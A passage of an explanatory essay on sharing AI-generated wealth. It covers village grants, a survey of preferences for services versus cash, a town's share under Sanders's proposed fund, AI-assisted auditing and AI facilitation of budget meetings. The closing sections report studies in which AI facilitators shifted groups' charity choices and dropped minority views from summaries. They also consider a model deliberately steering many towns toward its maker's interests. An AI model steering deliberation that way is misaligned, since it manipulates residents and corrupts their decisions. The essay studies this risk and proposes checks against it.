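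Somebody has to choose who gets the money within the recipient country. If foreigners pay individuals directly, they are making decisions about another country's resources, and if they pay its government, officials may divert the money or use it to win votes. Village grants are a possible compromise, and donors used them in Congo and Afghanistan partly because the state was weak there. But a hostile government can easily remove a committee that foreigners set up, as the Taliban did when they abolished the Afghan councils.

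Klinova, who leads humanitarian and development AI work at a United Nations innovation lab, argues that redistribution depends on powerful people remaining willing to share. She wants some protection for recipients' political power in case their labour matters less. She also thinks money is not enough, because markets neglect some of what poor countries need. An AI system that could discover drugs would not necessarily be used to seek treatments for diseases found mainly in poor countries, since few of the patients could pay.

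Dennis and colleagues suggest "sharing governance", which means giving poorer countries a part in writing the rules for AI. The United Nations examined seven recent international AI agreements and declarations and found that the G7 countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none. Joining such talks would not give a country a vote on what a company does. Wiaterek and Snoeij see more bargaining power in a large market like India, which was OpenAI's second-largest when they wrote. Companies may still need customers even if they no longer need workers.

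### What people say they want

People may not want AI wealth as cash. In 2026 two non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust, surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries. Respondents were asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 57% chose free public services such as health care and housing, and 10% chose cash, the least popular option.

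But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% of respondents wanted it to send cash straight to people, and only 9% wanted grants to governments or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust their governments to provide them. That fits the other answers, since 56% distrusted their government and 49% named corruption as a main worry about any AI fund.

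Another possible explanation is that the first question was about the respondent's own community, while the second was about a distant body that runs no hospitals or bus routes. Someone could reasonably want free buses from her council and cash from a foreign fund. Neither question asked how she would divide a single sum between services and cash, so a government cannot work out from the answers how to split a budget.

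Asked to choose between two futures, 52% preferred guaranteed jobs with shorter hours and 39% preferred a guaranteed income. Those who chose jobs mostly talked about purpose and the company of others. Yet only 27% thought their own job was good. The usual cash trials do not settle this disagreement, because recipients could have both the money and a job.

Respondents were cautious about electing the people in charge of a fund. For a new fund, 52% wanted a small team of experts, while 69% wanted a large representative council for one that had reached global scale. But 48% would choose the council's members mainly for their expertise, 34% would elect them and 11% would let governments appoint them. Under Sanders's bill the president would appoint the commission, which resembles the least popular option, although the survey asked about a global fund, not an American one.

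The survey is a weak guide to what the world thinks. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so everyone had reliable internet access. Two-thirds were under 35, and they tended to live in cities. The average of 16 participants per country is far too few to compare countries. The gap between 57% and 10% is so wide that a better sample would probably still favour services, but the narrower result on jobs might change.

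### One town's share

Suppose Congress passed Sanders's bill, the fund kept its estimated value of $7 trillion, and Congress released the full 5% each year, setting aside a tenth of that money for residents to allocate.

- The fund yields 5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year.
- Nine-tenths of that, $315 billion, pays each of 340 million people about $930.
- The other $35 billion comes to about $100 a person, or $1 million a year for a town of 10,000.
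- GoBifo spent 63 cents on facilitation for every dollar of grants. At the same rate, the town has $1,000,000 ÷ 1.63, or about $613,000, for projects and $387,000 for facilitation.

The 5% payout is the shakiest financial assumption. The largest AI companies pay out far less than 5% of their value in dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to make up the difference. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, it would lose the power to block a majority vote after the first sale, and its share of the votes would fall from half to about 30% in ten years. An AI fund may therefore have to choose between paying people well now and keeping control of the companies for them.

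The payments would also rise and fall with share prices. The public would own half of the shares, so it would bear half of any loss. If prices halved, the town's $1 million would become $500,000. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell, but this is true only in the sense that the Treasury would owe nothing. The bill averages the fund's value over several years, which would make the fall more gradual but not prevent it.

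The rules for spending the money could draw on the trials, though some choices would still be guesses.

| Rule | Evidence for it | What is still a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payments, with the amount announced to everyone | Indonesian rice cards that told families what they were due raised their subsidy | Whether 90% is the right share for cash |
| One body, named in advance, carries out the projects | Afghan leaders stole more food aid where nobody had put the new council in charge | Whether a town council would cut its own spending in response |
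| Residents propose the projects | Many Afghans said their council's list left out important projects | Whether open proposals would fix this, since no trial compared ways of writing the list |
| Secret ballot | Afghan leaders had less influence over ballots, and Indonesian and Kenyan villagers were happier with them | How many people would vote in a town, since the trials took place in villages |
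| Method of equal shares | Aarau's count in 2023 funded more projects, spread more widely | Whether residents would accept the results, since there is no randomised trial |
| Certain audits, with the findings read out in public | Road audits in Java and municipal audits in Brazil | Whether they would keep working year after year |
| Facilitation at 63 cents per dollar | GoBifo's buildings were still in use 11 years later | Whether a town needs anything like this much |

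The facilitation budget is the easiest of these to question. It would pay for four or five full-time staff, and Americans already have bank accounts, schools and town halls. A facilitator's cost also depends more on the number of meetings than on the size of the grant. If the town spent 20 cents on facilitation for every dollar on projects, it would have $833,000 for projects. Nobody has run a trial that shows what the town would lose by spending so little on facilitation.

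The audit is easier to justify when there is more money to steal. Olken's audits cut the share of spending that went missing by about 8 percentage points, which would be worth $49,000 a year on $613,000 of projects. An audit costing less than that would pay for itself, but only in a town where as large a share of spending goes missing as in the average village in his study.

Equal shares would help small groups get projects funded, but only if their members vote. If 2,000 people voted, each would control about $307, so 200 of them could pay for a $60,000 playground that nobody else wanted. In New York only about one resident in 80 took part. At that rate the town would have 125 voters, each controlling almost $5,000, and a sports club could decide most of the budget by getting its members to vote.

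The tenth reserved for local decisions is also a guess. People who wanted public services would probably ask for much more, and Alaskans who resented every cut in their dividend might ask for none.

### Auditors that read every receipt

AI could make it cheaper to check all these accounts. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a model to predict corruption in Brazilian municipalities from their budgets. In simulations, using the model's predictions to choose which municipalities to audit uncovered almost twice as many corrupt ones as choosing at random, for the same number of audits.

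A government could misuse such a model to send auditors mainly to its opponents. In a working-paper version, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni also simulated a rule that audited each party's municipalities at the same rate, and the gains were similar. A harder problem is that mayors could learn what the model looks for and adjust their budgets to avoid being flagged. The simulations don't account for this because they use records from before mayors had a reason to do it. If some audits stayed random, mayors would still face a risk of audit that they couldn't avoid by adjusting their budgets.

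AI can also help people check the auditors. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (Muço 2025) scores Brazilian audit reports by counting the terms they use for irregularities and combining the counts into an index. The scores account for 71–73% of the variation in counts made by human readers. Muço prefers this method to a large language model because it costs little, anyone can inspect it, and it will produce the same results in ten years. A citizens' group could use the index to compare its town with others.

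Language models can also check individual payments. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review, describes a government payroll audit in which ChatGPT compared accounting records with the regulations. It was 96% accurate and cut checking time by 83%. Newer models may well be better. But even at 96%, a check of 10,000 payments would produce 400 mistakes, and someone would have to sort out the case of each family whose payment it wrongly stopped.

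These tools read documents, so they would have missed much of the theft that Olken's engineers found by digging holes in the roads. AI would make it cheaper to check whether each person received the $930, since the records are simple and recipients know whether they were paid. To check a playground, a person or machine would still have to inspect it on site.

### A chatbot in the chair

Facilitation costs more than auditing, so AI could save more money there. If it halved the town's facilitation costs, projects would get about $760,000 instead of $613,000. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that language models can translate, help people put their views into words and summarise thousands of comments, at very little cost per additional participant. Meetings with trained facilitators rarely include more than a few hundred people.

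Participants seem to accept AI in this role. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gelauff and co-authors, in which people rated discussions with an AI moderator as highly as those with a human one on several questions, such as whether the group had considered opposing arguments. In a British study by Tessler and co-authors, participants preferred an AI mediator's group statements to those written by human mediators.

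The saving is in the mediator's time, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion goes on. A woman with no free evening for a budget meeting gains little from this saving, although she might be able to take part for ten minutes on her phone.

The strongest warning comes from a Google DeepMind study of AI facilitators, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). Groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide a donation among three charities. In the larger of the study's two experiments, 225 groups each held one discussion without AI, one with an AI that summarised what people had said, and one with an AI that asked them questions. The groups' final choices decided how part of $7,200 went to charity.

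The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, possibly because most groups already agreed by the end, which left little room for improvement. People still preferred having a facilitator, and often said it made sure everyone was heard. But the transcripts showed that participation was just as uneven with a facilitator as without one, and groups sent about 14 messages per discussion with a facilitator and 15 without. A town that judged its AI facilitator by a satisfaction survey would therefore not find out who had taken part.

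The AI facilitators also changed where some of the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning AI than without AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues suspect that the AI repeated unusual suggestions from the discussion, making them seem like a reasonable starting point. The true effect may be smaller, because they had not planned this test in advance and these were among the largest shifts across the nine charities they looked at. They also had no human facilitators for comparison, and they used fast, cheap models that companies have since improved on. A better model might influence groups less by accident, but it could also be better at steering them deliberately.

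Human facilitators influence groups too, as the discussion leaders in São Tomé did. But different people push in different directions, so their influence partly cancels out across a country. One model chairing meetings in 34,000 towns could push them all in the same direction. A shift of 5.5 points would move about $34,000 a year in the town of 10,000, which residents might never notice. Nationally, it would move about $1.2 billion.

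AI summaries carry a similar risk. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that language models under-represent minority views when they summarise comments, and that the order of the comments affects the summary. In a budget process, a request for wheelchair ramps from a few dozen people could disappear before anyone votes on it. Proposals should therefore reach the ballot in residents' own words, with any AI summary beside them.

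The companies that owned the AI facilitators might also have a stake in the outcome. A town could be using a model to help it discuss whether to allow a data centre, when the model's maker wanted to build the data centre and the maker's profits paid for the town's dividend. Enríquez and colleagues recommend using open-source tools that outsiders can inspect, making the AI's help optional, and keeping it out of the formal decision. If thousands of towns took part, a government could also randomly assign each town one company's model or a human facilitator every year. If the towns with one model kept choosing different projects from the rest, auditors would have good evidence that the model was steering them.
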